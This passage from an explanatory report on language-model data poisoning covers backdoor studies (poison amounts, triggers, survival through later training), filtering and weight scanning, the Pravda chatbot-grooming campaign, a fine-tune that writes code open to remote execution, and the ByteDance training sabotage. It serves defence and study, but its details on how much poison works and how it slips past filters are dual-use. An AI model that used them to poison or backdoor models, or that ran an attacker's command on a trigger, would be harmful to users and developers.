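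Their results also allow a rough test of whether the amount of poison or its share of the training data matters more, although they do not make this comparison. A model with 65 million parameters at a poison rate of 0.01% and one with 709 million at 0.001% were each trained on about 260,000 to 280,000 poisoned tokens. The preference for the attacker's company rose by 9.5 percentage points in the smaller model and 11.1 in the larger. With ten times as much poison in each, it rose by 18.6 and 17.6 points. The same amount of poison had nearly the same effect in both models, although its share of the data differed tenfold.

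In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to produce a much more dangerous behaviour, in which an agent working on a user's computer downloads and runs an attacker's program. They poisoned only the pre-training data, at a rate of 0.1%, and then trained the models further on clean data, as a developer would. One kind of trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was ordinary text that could already be in the user's own request. The table gives the results after all further training, for the more effective of two ways of writing the poison.

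| Parameters | Natural trigger, one attempt | Natural trigger, at least once in 32 attempts | Rare trigger, one attempt | Rare trigger, at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

The figures for 32 attempts are more alarming, and they are relevant to an attacker who can wait until many users have met the trigger. The larger models were easier to poison in every column. But results varied greatly between otherwise identical runs. With the natural trigger, the three 1.7-billion-parameter models scored between 24.4% and 83.5% over 32 attempts.

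The attack also took a lot of poison, since a rate of 0.1% meant 100 million tokens. When Hu and colleagues used 250 documents instead, no model of any size ran the attacker's program. But their documents were only about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contained an eighth as much text as the 250 in the gibberish study. A fairer comparison is their test with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, in which the rare trigger worked on the largest model for 1.4% of prompts in 32 attempts. So about the same amount of text that reliably made a model write gibberish had almost no effect when the aim was a specific harmful action that had to survive further training.

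These experiments do not make clear whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters more for complex behaviour. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the success rates from smallest to largest model were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%. Each rate comes from a single run, and together they fit no simple rule. The results do show that 250 is not a general figure for poisoning a language model. The number needed appears to depend heavily on the behaviour. Neither of the 2026 studies tested models above 4 billion parameters.

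### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Some backdoors can be removed from a model, though people sometimes claim otherwise. Evidence of removal comes partly from the 250-document study itself. The table shows what was left of five planted behaviours after further training on clean data.

| Planted behaviour | Model | Later training | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer harmful requests after a trigger | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 100,000 harmless examples | Almost nothing |
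| Answer in German after a trigger | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 examples of answering in English | Success rate below 30% |
| Answer in German after a trigger | Pythia, 6.9 billion | 2,000 examples of answering in English | Almost nothing |
| Prefer one company, no trigger | Graf and colleagues' model, 1.3 billion | Fine-tuning for chat and safety | 2.6 of 19.0 percentage points |
| Run an attacker's program after a natural trigger | Hu and colleagues' model, 4 billion | Fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning | Success in 92.7% of cases within 32 attempts |

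In the Llama experiment, Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the beginning of fine-tuning and followed it with ordinary harmless examples. The backdoor faded even though none of those examples concerned it. When they continued pre-training Pythia on clean text, the German backdoor also weakened, but slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier batches. In one of these runs, phrases resembling the trigger sometimes set off the backdoor at first, but clean training soon stopped this.

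The corrective examples worked faster, but writing them required knowing what the unwanted behaviour was. Souly and colleagues trained the models to answer German questions in English, so they needed to know that the unwanted behaviour was answering in German, though they did not need to know the trigger. Developers can also write corrective examples for harmful requests without knowing the trigger, because safety training already teaches models to refuse such requests. They cannot write them for a behaviour they do not suspect.

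This may be why Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived. None of their clean training addressed the unwanted command, and the trigger never appeared in it. Success actually rose during the first round of fine-tuning, which taught the model to carry out tasks on a computer and so gave it the means to act on what it had learned earlier. The preference training and reinforcement learning that followed barely changed the rate. (Hu and colleagues cite the 250-document study as earlier evidence of survival through post-training, but Souly and colleagues say that they did not test a realistic version of it.)

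The two 2026 studies found opposite effects of model size. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, larger models kept more of the backdoor. In Graf and colleagues', at the highest poison rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its bias after fine-tuning, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The results may differ because the backdoor in the first study had a trigger and the bias in the second did not. Fine-tuning directly changes the ordinary answers that such a bias affects, whereas a backdoor is inactive throughout clean training. Hubinger and colleagues, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), also found that backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models, but they planted theirs through fine-tuning rather than pre-training. Zhang and colleagues poisoned pre-training data and found that backdoors that made a model produce gibberish survived later training, while those that made it comply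 with harmful requests mostly did not. Neither developers nor attackers can therefore be sure whether a backdoor will survive later training.

### Filtering the text and tracing the poison

To improve quality, developers already discard most of what they collect from the web. To find out how much poison would get through this filtering, Graf and colleagues took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and replaced readers' comments with poisoned text in their own copies. They then processed the pages with the open tools used to build Dolma 3, a large public training dataset.

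About 3.4% of the pages had comments. The software that extracts text from a page kept 71.9% of the planted ones. Of the pages that remained, 28.8% passed the general rules on matters such as length and repetition, 40.4% of those passed the language filter, and 47.1% of those passed the quality filter, which leaves 5.5%. For a page chosen at random from the archive, the chance that an attacker could plant a comment and have it reach the training data is

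0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.13%

The filters therefore removed nearly 95% of the poisoned pages that reached them, but not because of the poison. Pages with genuine comments survived at a similar rate of 7.2%. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to try to poison between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 into a dataset, which they consider possible with automated posting. The estimate favours the attacker in one respect, because their comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in the gibberish study were many times longer. It also leaves out spam protection that websites run on their own servers. They also found that text in automatically placed advertisements would hardly ever reach a training set, because it does not appear in the plain text that the tools extract.

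Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish poison but kept the meaning of about two thirds of the planted false claims. The gibberish backdoor in the 250-document study is therefore among the easiest poisons to filter out, while plausible statements in ordinary prose are among the hardest.

If a small number of poisoned documents is enough for an attack, a filter has to catch nearly all of those posted. An attacker who needs 250 and posts 2,500 fails only if the filter removes more than 90% of them. Graf and colleagues suggest three defenses but did not test them: treating comments separately from the main text of a page, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to see what strangers have added.

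A developer who sees a finished model misbehave can try to trace the behaviour to its training data. If the trigger is a fixed phrase and the developer has kept the training text, an ordinary search will find every document that contains the phrase. For less obvious triggers, researchers use methods that estimate how each document changed the model's weights and whether that change made the suspicious output more likely. These methods require a lot of computation for a large model and a web-sized dataset. Both approaches can begin only after someone has noticed the behaviour, and a good backdoor is designed to keep it from being noticed.

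Once the developer has found the documents, the surest remedy is to delete them and repeat all of pre-training. In the runs with 250 documents, the backdoor appeared only after 45% to 75% of the training, so a developer who had kept earlier copies of the model might be able to spend less by continuing from one of them with cleaned data. Souly and colleagues did not test this, and if a copy had already been trained on some of the poisoned documents, fewer new ones might be enough to create the backdoor later.

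### Scanning a finished model

A company that downloads an open-weight model usually cannot inspect its training data, so it has to look for backdoors in the model itself. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a scan that reads only the model's weights, without running it, and ranks every token in the vocabulary by how suspicious it is. For all 14 ordinary backdoors planted by fine-tuning, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. The scan still worked in 12 of 14 cases when the attacker had left the layers it reads untouched, and in 10 of 12 when the attacker had retrained those layers on clean data to hide the traces. Khilar worked alone and tested two models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, that are tiny by current standards, so others need to test the method on larger models.

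Defenders can also flag unusual strings in users' prompts as possible triggers. Souly and colleagues note that this may produce false alarms, because genuine prompts contain many odd strings. This check would also miss a natural trigger like the one in Hu and colleagues' experiments, where the user's own request contained nothing strange.

Hu and colleagues therefore recommend watching what an agent does. Whatever the trigger, their backdoor could do harm only by running a particular command, and software outside the model can block that command, ask a person to confirm it, or run the agent where it cannot reach anything valuable. *SilentCall* likewise proposes defences that inspect an agent's calls to other software. These measures do not require finding the poison or understanding the weights. They offer little protection when the harmful output is only text, such as a biased recommendation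 or a subtle flaw in code, because there is no forbidden action to block.

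## Attempts to poison AI systems outside the laboratory

Researchers who poison a model in a laboratory know exactly what they added to the training data, and they can train a clean copy for comparison. Outsiders studying a commercial chatbot have neither advantage. To show that an attacker has poisoned one, they need separate evidence that somebody tried, that the poisoned material reached the model, and that the model behaves differently because of it. Attempts are easy to find, but there doesn't seem to be public evidence of all three for any widely used model.

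### The Pravda network

The best-known attempt involves about 150 websites that publish pro-Russian material under the name Pravda, Russian for "truth", and have no connection with the newspaper. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), about 40 of the sites are in Russian and have addresses that refer to regions of Ukraine. The network republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and writes nothing itself. Danshyna reports in *Don't ask ChatGPT* that the French agency Viginum traced the sites' administration to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. Sadeghi and Blachez, who work for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, put the network's 2024 output at 3.6 million articles, or nearly 10,000 a day, in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence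 Tools* (2025).

The American Sunlight Project, a research group, argued in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers, and called the practice "LLM grooming". Its staff were more careful about motive in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, where they wrote only of a "potential intent". Sadeghi and Blachez also quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told a conference of Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI" by spreading Russian narratives. His remark shows that people in these circles had the idea, but it is weaker evidence that the idea works, since propagandists have budgets to justify and often exaggerate their influence.

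NewsGuard then tested whether the attempt had worked by trying 15 false stories from the network on ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Claude (Shumlianskyi, 2025, *Russia 'Infected' Chatbots with Propaganda*). The chatbots repeated the stories 33% of the time.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed study in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, disputes this result. It criticises NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions or its scoring rules, for choosing obscure questions designed to get around safety filters, and for not distinguishing answers that repeated a false claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation.

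In their own test, on 22 April 2025, the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. The chatbots cited Pravda sites only in answers to narrow questions.

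| Kind of question | Questions | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad claims that major news outlets had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Claims taken from NewsGuard's audit | 5 | 160 | 14 |
| Very specific claims that closely matched Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 |

The researchers attribute this pattern to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches the web for an invented detail about a biological laboratory in Armenia may find little besides a Pravda page. If this explanation is right, ordinary users would rarely see the material, because they would have to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards would also have to fail.

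This study's numbers are easier to interpret than NewsGuard's, but it is small. The 416 answers come from only 52 combinations of question and chatbot, each tried eight times. Three of the four chatbots contradicted themselves on a false claim in only 3% to 4% of comparisons, so the repeats added little information. The 8% average also combines very different rates for different chatbots. Nearly all the citations came from Copilot, which gave 104 of the answers, so it must have cited the network in close to a third of them. Of the 30 answers that cited a Pravda site without relying on it for a false claim, about a third presented it as one source among "conflicting reports", which does little to warn readers.

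Grooming and data voids can also both be at work, though the study treats them as rival explanations. The researchers argue that if grooming worked, citations should appear in answers to all kinds of questions. But false articles are most likely to be cited where little else competes with them, whoever put them there and why. A propagandist who understood this would choose neglected subjects on purpose, and the researchers acknowledge that people can create data voids artificially. The lack of competing material explains how a false page gets into an answer, but doesn't show whether anyone intended it to.

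### Search results and training data

Most chatbots can now search the web while they answer. The software sends a query to a search engine and copies text from the pages it finds into the model's prompt, and the model then writes its answer from that prompt. Searching does not change the model's weights. A false article can therefore affect answers as soon as the search engine lists it, but only when a search returns it, and it stops affecting them when the provider blocks the site.

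Training data change a model's weights. An article in the pre-training data may influence answers many months later, even with search switched off, and with no link to show where the claim came from. Deleting the article from the web afterwards does not change the model. Only manipulating training data counts as data poisoning in the strict sense, and it is much harder to demonstrate from outside.

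Reports on the Pravda network often don't distinguish between articles that chatbots find through search and articles in their training data. Sadeghi and Blachez write that the network infiltrates the "retrieved data" of chatbots, which suggests search. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* states that the articles end up in training data, but the audit it cites examined chatbots' answers, and nobody can tell from those what a training set contains.

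The limited evidence mostly suggests that chatbots found Pravda pages through search rather than in their training data. An answer with a working link to a Pravda page has almost certainly come from a search, and the Misinformation Review study found no invented web addresses, which language models often produce when they lack the information for an answer. AI companies also train on much the same public web, so the large gap between Copilot and the other chatbots probably comes from how each product searches and which sites it treats as reliable. ExecutiveGov, a news site for US government contractors, mentions follow-up research by the Atlantic Council that also found popular chatbots citing the network.

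Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, although it hardly ever cited a Pravda site. It may have learned these claims from its training data, or it may have accepted the premise of the question. Even if the claims came from its training data, Pravda may not have been the source, because the network copies its articles from outlets that had already published the same claims online.

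The network is large enough that it could conceivably affect training. If its articles average 500 tokens, which is a guess, a year's output is 1.8 billion tokens, or 0.018% of a dataset of ten trillion. That is within the range of poison rates, 0.001% to 0.1%, with which Graf and colleagues shifted the preferences of small models. But developers remove duplicates and low-quality pages, which would probably eliminate most articles from a network that republishes the same stories on 150 sites. The network's claims about the war in Ukraine also compete with a great deal of accurate reporting, whereas the 250 documents that gave language models a backdoor used a made-up tag for which there was no competing text.

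A developer could settle much of this by searching its training data for the network's addresses and asking its model the audit questions with search turned off. No company appears to have published such a check. Both audits date from spring 2025, and developers have replaced their leading models several times since.

The same doubt applies to a case involving Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Bühler and Schutera call it "Grok !Pliny" and give it as an example of how text planted across the internet can undermine a model's safeguards. They did not test it and cite only a post on X. Grok can search the web, so it could have found the planted text that way without having been trained on it. Unless someone reproduces the effect with search turned off, the case shouldn't count as a known instance of poisoning.

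### A model poisoned in an hour

In July 2026 news sites reported a poisoning experiment that clearly changed a model's behaviour. It was run by Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for Semgrep, a company that makes software for finding flaws in code. According to Digital Trends, which took the story from The Register, she first fine-tuned an open-weight model to switch between JavaScript coding conventions even when instructed not to. This proved easy, so she tried something more harmful. After training on ten poisoned examples, the model reliably wrote code vulnerable to remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The work cost less than $100 and took about an hour. Larger models were easier to poison than smaller ones.

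Assodigitale's *Ricercatrice dimostra quanto sia facile avvelenare i modelli AI open-weight* quotes the researcher as saying, "I did a proper backdoor". Digital Trends does not name the model, give a success rate or mention a trigger. Whether there was a trigger matters because security specialists also use "backdoor" for a flaw that lets an intruder into a program. If the model wrote insecure code in response to every request, the backdoor was in the programs it produced, and an ordinary code scanner would have a fair chance of finding it. Testers could easily miss the backdoor if the model needed a trigger.

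Paxton-Fear's ten examples can't be compared directly with the 250 documents in the pre-training study, because she fine-tuned her own copy of a model. Someone who does this decides how many clean examples to include, how often the model sees each poisoned one and how far each example moves the weights. Souly and colleagues found that such settings strongly affect how many poisoned examples an attack needs. Paxton-Fear also had no filter or reviewer to get past. Technically, she did what any company does when it adapts an open-weight model to its own needs, but with poisoned examples.

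Paxton-Fear poisoned her own copy of a model. Anyone who downloaded the developer's original afterwards got the same weights as before, so she could have harmed people only by persuading them to use her version. Her demonstration also provides almost no evidence about how hard it is for an outsider to poison someone else's model, because an outsider controls only the text he writes.

Poisoned models are a real danger because developers routinely download versions of popular models that strangers have fine-tuned for a particular job. In *Trained to betray*, a post by Microsoft's security researchers, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. However, such attacks aren't known to have happened on any significant scale. Semgrep, Paxton-Fear's employer, wrote in *You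 Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (July 2026) that there was no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open-source model.

Semgrep's larger claim was that a poisoned model might go unnoticed, because specialists can take apart an ordinary program but not a model's weights. *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a sharp reply on the security blog flyingpenguin, pointed out that a malicious fine-tune is a new file with a new checksum, so people who insist on the original release are safe. It said software distributors solved this sort of problem years ago by having publishers sign their files. It added that every known method of detecting a backdoor needs some access to the model. On this view, open weights make an audit possible, while the provider of a closed model can change it at any time without telling customers.

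The blog is right about people who use the original model. A signature is less useful to someone who wants a version fine-tuned by a stranger, because it proves who published the file but not what the publisher did to it. On detection, the blog cites a test in which Anthropic's researchers examined activity inside models they had backdoored themselves, and scored above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. But the researchers knew what they had planted, and the buyer of an unfamiliar model does not. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presented its findings in February as groundwork for a practical scanner, which fairly describes the state of the field. Semgrep is about right if it means that nobody should rely on detection yet, though a claim that detection never works would be too pessimistic.

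Both sides cite a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson. He described a compiler (the program that turns source code into a working program) that secretly put a backdoor into everything it compiled, including later versions of itself. Reading the source code would not reveal the backdoor. Semgrep concludes that users have to trust everything that went into building a system. The blog replies that programmers found a remedy, which is to rebuild the compiler independently and compare the results. It says the equivalent for a model would be to retrain it from verified data. This works only if the developer publishes the data along with the weights, and few people could afford to retrain a large model anyway.

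### Poisoning as protest

Some people poison data openly. Artists who object to companies training image generators on their work can use Nightshade, a program that alters a picture slightly before they post it. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* explains that the altered picture looks almost the same to a person but is harder for an AI system to learn from. Shafahi and colleagues' clean-label frogs also looked almost unchanged to people.

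By 2026 the protest had spread to text. TechRadar describes a growing online movement whose members want to flood the web with misleading AI-generated content, or upload corrupted information in the hope that future models will be trained on it. They reason that if scraped data make models unreliable, companies will have less incentive to take creative work without permission or to build ever larger systems. Artists and authors are still fighting over the use of their work in training, which may explain why some would prefer a method that doesn't depend on courts or companies' consent.

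TechRadar sympathises with the complaint but opposes poisoning as a remedy. It argues that commercial models are hard to spoil because companies filter their data, while hospitals, banks and government agencies may use systems with narrower datasets and fewer checks. It also says that chatbots already make plenty of factual mistakes and that the movement would add more. The worry about hospitals seems a little overdone, because a medical system that learns from private patient records is not trained on what protesters post on the web. It would be exposed mainly if its makers had started from a general model trained on those posts.

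Neither form of protest seems to have had a measured effect on a commercial model, and for text any effect is likely to be small. The movement wants to make models worse in general, and that kind of damage depends on the share of the training data that is bad. ExecutiveGov cites a press report of research in which poisoning 3% of the training data cut accuracy by 11%. Three per cent of a ten-trillion-token dataset is 300 billion tokens, well over a hundred times the estimate above for the Pravda network's yearly output.

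Protesters have many places to post comments. Graf and colleagues estimate that planted comments could reach 0.13% of Common Crawl pages, about twice Wikipedia's share of the Dolma 3 training set. But that figure assumes that someone has posted on every page that allows comments, and a comment is usually a small part of its page.

Plausible false claims survive a developer's processing better than gibberish does, so the text most likely to reach a model is also the text most likely to mislead human readers. Nightshade largely avoids this problem because people who look at the picture still see what the artist drew. It also affects only developers who train on that artist's work, which makes it easier to justify than filling the web with falsehoods that anyone may read.

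### The 2025 guidance on data security

In May 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and US and foreign partner agencies issued an information sheet on AI data security. It treats the data used to develop, test and operate an AI system as part of the system's supply chain. According to ExecutiveGov, it advises government agencies, owners of critical infrastructure and private companies to verify the origin of data when they collect it and to run quality controls on it. Companies are not required to follow this advice.

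Filtering by source is best suited to the Pravda network. A developer who records the web address of every document can remove 150 known sites in one step, and a company that runs a chatbot with live search can block the same addresses. The operators could register new ones, so somebody has to keep the list current. Quality controls might also catch articles that the network publishes many times.

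Checking provenance helps less with comments and other text that strangers add to respectable websites. The address is genuine and the rest of the page may be good, so a check on the site as a whole would pass the page. The developer would need to know who wrote each part of it. Checksums don't help if the text was already there when they were recorded.

The advice would not have helped against Paxton-Fear's model, because it is meant for honest developers trying to avoid bad data, and in her experiment the attacker chose the data. A company that downloads such a model needs a record of the model's own provenance, meaning who trained it, which model they started from and what data they used. Semgrep calls for a similar record, along with independent auditors who can examine the data and the training.

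A provenance check would not flag a picture altered with Nightshade, because the picture really does come from the artist's own page. But the check would show the developer whose picture it was. A developer who then left out the work of artists who object to its use would avoid most of the poison without having to detect it.

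## ByteDance, 2024: a training run disrupted by an insider

An insider may already have an account on the training machines, while an outsider who plants poisoned data has to wait for a developer to collect it. In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with its training machines. Chinese newspapers usually call the case "poisoning", but public accounts describe interference with software, not training data, which makes it sabotage rather than data poisoning in the strict sense.

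### What ByteDance confirmed and what the court decided

ByteDance confirmed the intern's dismissal on 19 October 2024, after rumours spread on Chinese social media. Chen reports in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* that the intern worked on the company's advertising technology team, and that ByteDance accused him of "maliciously interfering" with a model-training project. The company said this was a research project and that its online services and main large models were unaffected.

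According to rumours, the damage involved 8,000 graphics processors and more than ten million dollars. ByteDance called these figures seriously exaggerated, as 杨 (2026) reports on the technology site DoNews. Fortune nevertheless presented the $10 million as fact in its headline for Rogelberg's *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (2024).

ByteDance had an obvious reason to play down the damage in public, but in court it had reason to emphasize it. It sued the former intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, according to Wang and Jin, in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*. The claim doesn't measure the loss, since a company may ask an intern for less than it lost, but it doesn't support the larger figure either.

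A Beijing court of first instance has since ordered the former intern to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, but rejected the 8-million-yuan claim and the demand for an apology, according to the technology desk of the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网科技, *被字节开除员工估值2亿美元，“被投毒方陈述”流出*, 2026). ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026. IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*, which summarises his Bloomberg interview, says he also lost all his wages. He has said that the 500,000 yuan equals his three years of wages plus some of the company's legal costs, so the lost wages may be part of that sum rather than a separate penalty.

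### Ten days, two months or four

Everyone involved now agrees that the intern interfered with someone else's training jobs. After his dismissal, he repeatedly denied it and blamed another intern, according to a ByteDance insider quoted in 聯合新聞網's *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬*, a 2024 report from Taiwan. In October 2026 he gave his own account on a podcast, and several former colleagues responded with a long document, which three of them signed by name. The accounts differ on how long the interference lasted and what it affected.

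| Account | Duration | What he interfered with |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's notice to its staff, November 2024 | June to July 2024 | Training for a research project |
| The former intern, October 2026 | About five times in roughly ten days | Another intern's programs |
| Former colleagues, October 2026 | Four months | A small research project, then a much larger one on generating video |

They also disagree about his motive. ByteDance told its staff he was unhappy with how his team shared out its resources. He says he never lacked computing power, and that he acted because the other intern was shutting down colleagues' programs and their manager had done nothing about it.

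All of these accounts come from parties with a stake in the matter. The former intern has recently raised nearly $30 million for his own company, and the colleagues say they lost months of work because of him. 凤凰网科技 checked the identities of the three signatories and found that two were joint first authors on the video project. This suggests that the document is genuine but does not prove its claims. ByteDance's dates are probably the safest to use, since the company had its own records and had already investigated, but its notice may cover only what the company could prove.

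According to the colleagues' document, which is the most detailed account of how the interference came to light, training on the video project kept going wrong from May to July 2024. The team read logs, restarted jobs and tried to reproduce the faults on other machines. Because the faults came and went, they could not tell whether a change had fixed anything when a job ran normally after it. On 30 July, a team member investigating another failure happened to notice code on one machine that somebody appeared to have altered by hand. Login records showed that only the intern and the machine's owner had used that machine. The next day the team found more suspicious code in the intern's own directory.

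If this is right, the team took months to realise there was an attacker, then about a day to identify him. The colleagues also allege that he attended the meetings where they tried to work out the cause. He denies affecting anyone's research except that of the intern he was targeting, though he says he apologised at an internal meeting for wasting people's time.

### One slow machine among thousands

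At each step of synchronous training, every machine uses its own data to compute a gradient, a list with one number for each weight that indicates how that weight should change. The machines then average their gradients, make the same change to their copies of the weights and start the next step together.

A step therefore takes as long as its slowest machine. If 999 machines need 10 seconds and one needs 15, the 999 wait for five seconds at every step and the whole run takes 50% longer. Small delays also become common when there are many machines. If each of 10,000 machines has a chance of 1 in 10,000 of being slow at a given step, the chance that at least one of them is slow is

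1 − 0.9999^10,000 = 63%

When one machine stops completely, the whole training job normally stops too, and engineers or their software have to restart it from the last saved copy of the model. Meta reported in 2024 that its training of Llama 3, on 16,384 graphics processors, was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per processor, a run on 100,000 processors would be interrupted about every half hour. Hardware and recovery software have changed since then, so this estimate illustrates how failures increase with size and is not a forecast for runs in 2026.

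Interruptions this frequent make sabotage hard to notice. At Meta's rate, a run on 16,384 processors would have about 78 interruptions in ten days, and the count would often be nine higher or lower by chance. Five deliberate stops in ten days, which is roughly what the former intern admits to, would be hard to distinguish from that variation. On 100 processors, the same rate gives one interruption about every three weeks, so five in ten days would be very conspicuous. The first project in the colleagues' account used no more than 100 processors. But research code is often new and breaks without sabotage, so a small team will usually suspect its own bug long before it suspects a colleague.

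Finding the cause is harder still when the fault is intermittent. Suppose one machine out of 1,024 is bad. If the fault appears in every test, the team can find the machine in ten rounds by testing half the machines, keeping whichever half contains the fault, and repeating. If the fault appears in only one test in five, one clean run is weak evidence that a group of machines is sound. The team would need 14 clean runs to be about 95% sure, because a group containing the bad machine has a 4% chance (0.8^14) of passing all 14. The search could then take 140 runs, assuming that the fault stays in one place and that nobody is switching it on and off.

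### Errors without an error message

Silent data corruption is harder to notice than a stopped job, because a processor returns a wrong result and reports no error. The cause can be a manufacturing defect, wear or stray radiation. In synchronous training, the machines average their results, so the error spreads to every machine's weights. Any copy of the model saved afterwards also contains the error, so restarting from the latest copy doesn't help, and the team has to work out how far back to go.

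Meta attributed only six of its 419 interruptions to silent data corruption. That count can include only the cases its engineers noticed.

The harm a wrong number does depends on which part of it is wrong. Computers store numbers as rows of bits, each 0 or 1. In one common 16-bit format, one bit gives the sign, five set the scale and ten give the digits. Flipping the last digit bit changes 0.5 to about 0.5005, while flipping the highest scale bit changes it to 32,768. A single enormous weight can swamp everything else a network computes. Researchers at the University of Toronto showed in 2025 that deliberately flipping one well-placed bit in a graphics processor's memory could ruin a model's accuracy.

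Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let the hardware repair a single flipped bit, but this makes the memory somewhat slower or somewhat reduces its capacity. Error correction cannot help if the processor calculates the wrong number and then stores it correctly.

A large wrong number shows up as a jump in the model's measured error, but a small one looks like an unlucky batch of data or badly chosen training settings, both of which researchers expect to see often when working on a new method. According to an unconfirmed 2024 report relayed by 聯合新聞網, ByteDance's training results swung up and down while engineers failed to find the reason. That would be far harder to diagnose than the stopped or hung programs the former intern describes. The disagreement about what he did therefore also affects how long it could have gone unnoticed, since ten days is plausible for stopped programs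 and four months for unexplained results.

### Taking the median instead of the mean

A training system can limit the harm from one bad machine by combining the gradients in a way that ignores extreme values, which engineers call robust averaging. Suppose that five machines calculate the gradient for one weight. Four of them get 1, and the fifth, through a fault or on purpose, sends −100. The mean is

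(1 + 1 + 1 + 1 − 100) / 5 = −19.2

so the weight moves a long way in the wrong direction. The median, which is the middle number when all five are in order, is 1. The bad machine could send minus a million and the median would still be 1. The system does the same for every other weight.

This kind of protection is most useful when the participants have little reason to trust one another, as in federated learning, where many separate parties train one model together without sharing their data. Wei and Liu (2024) note in *Trustworthy Distributed AI Systems* that such participants are more exposed to compromise, partly because they belong to different organisations. Wei and Liu also warn that an attacker may compromise the server that combines the gradients, and then it no longer matters which formula the server is supposed to use.

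Inside one company's data centre, the median has several drawbacks. Honest machines send somewhat different gradients because they see different data, and the median combines them less precisely than the mean does. If the gradients follow a bell curve and there are many machines, the median's variance is π/2 (about 1.57) times that of the mean, so the developer would need about 57% more gradients at each step for an equally precise result. The median is also slower to calculate. Machines can compute a mean by keeping a running sum as the numbers pass from one to the next, but for a median they have to collect the separate values and sort them, for each of billions of weights.

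A less obvious drawback of using the median is that the model can fail to learn from rare examples. If four machines have batches with nothing relevant to a certain weight, they send 0, while a fifth whose batch contains an unusual language correctly sends 10. With the mean, which is 2, the model learns a little from the example, but with the median, which is 0, it learns nothing. The formula cannot distinguish a working machine with unusual data from a faulty one.

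The protection fails completely if most of the machines are bad. With gradients of 1, 1, −100, −100 and −100, the median is −100. A careful attacker can also do some damage with fewer machines. If five honest machines would send 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, the median is 1.0. An attacker who controls the last two can lower the median to 0.6 by making both send 0.6, and none of the numbers looks out of place. Such a shift could matter a good deal if repeated over thousands of steps.

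Training a large model also produces fewer gradients to compare than there are processors, because one copy of the model may be spread over many processors. If each copy takes 128 processors, a run on 16,384 has only 128 complete gradients, and one bad processor can corrupt a whole gradient.

Whether a median would have helped ByteDance depends largely on where the altered code was. The colleagues found it on one machine, and a median might have limited the effect of bad gradients from that machine. The unconfirmed report from 2024 placed the code in something the team shared. In that case, every machine could have run the same bad code, making the median as wrong as the mean. When a program hangs, a median helps only if the system can also continue without the missing gradient.

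### Which defences would have helped

Banerjee and Aarne describe four lines of defence for AI systems: securing the infrastructure, auditing the data, auditing the finished model, and AI control, which means watching a model in use and blocking harmful actions. They designed these mainly to counter hidden backdoors and secret loyalties, and they think all four are underdeveloped.

Securing the infrastructure would probably have helped ByteDance most. Banerjee and Aarne say this includes strict access controls, tamper-proof logs and insider-threat programmes. According to the colleagues, the login records were good enough to identify the intern almost at once, but nobody consulted them until someone had found the altered code by luck. Either of two automatic checks might have saved months without requiring any understanding of the model: an alert when a person logs in to a colleague's machine,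 or a program that compares the code on every machine with an approved version before each job, using the same kind of checksum that exposes a swapped model file.

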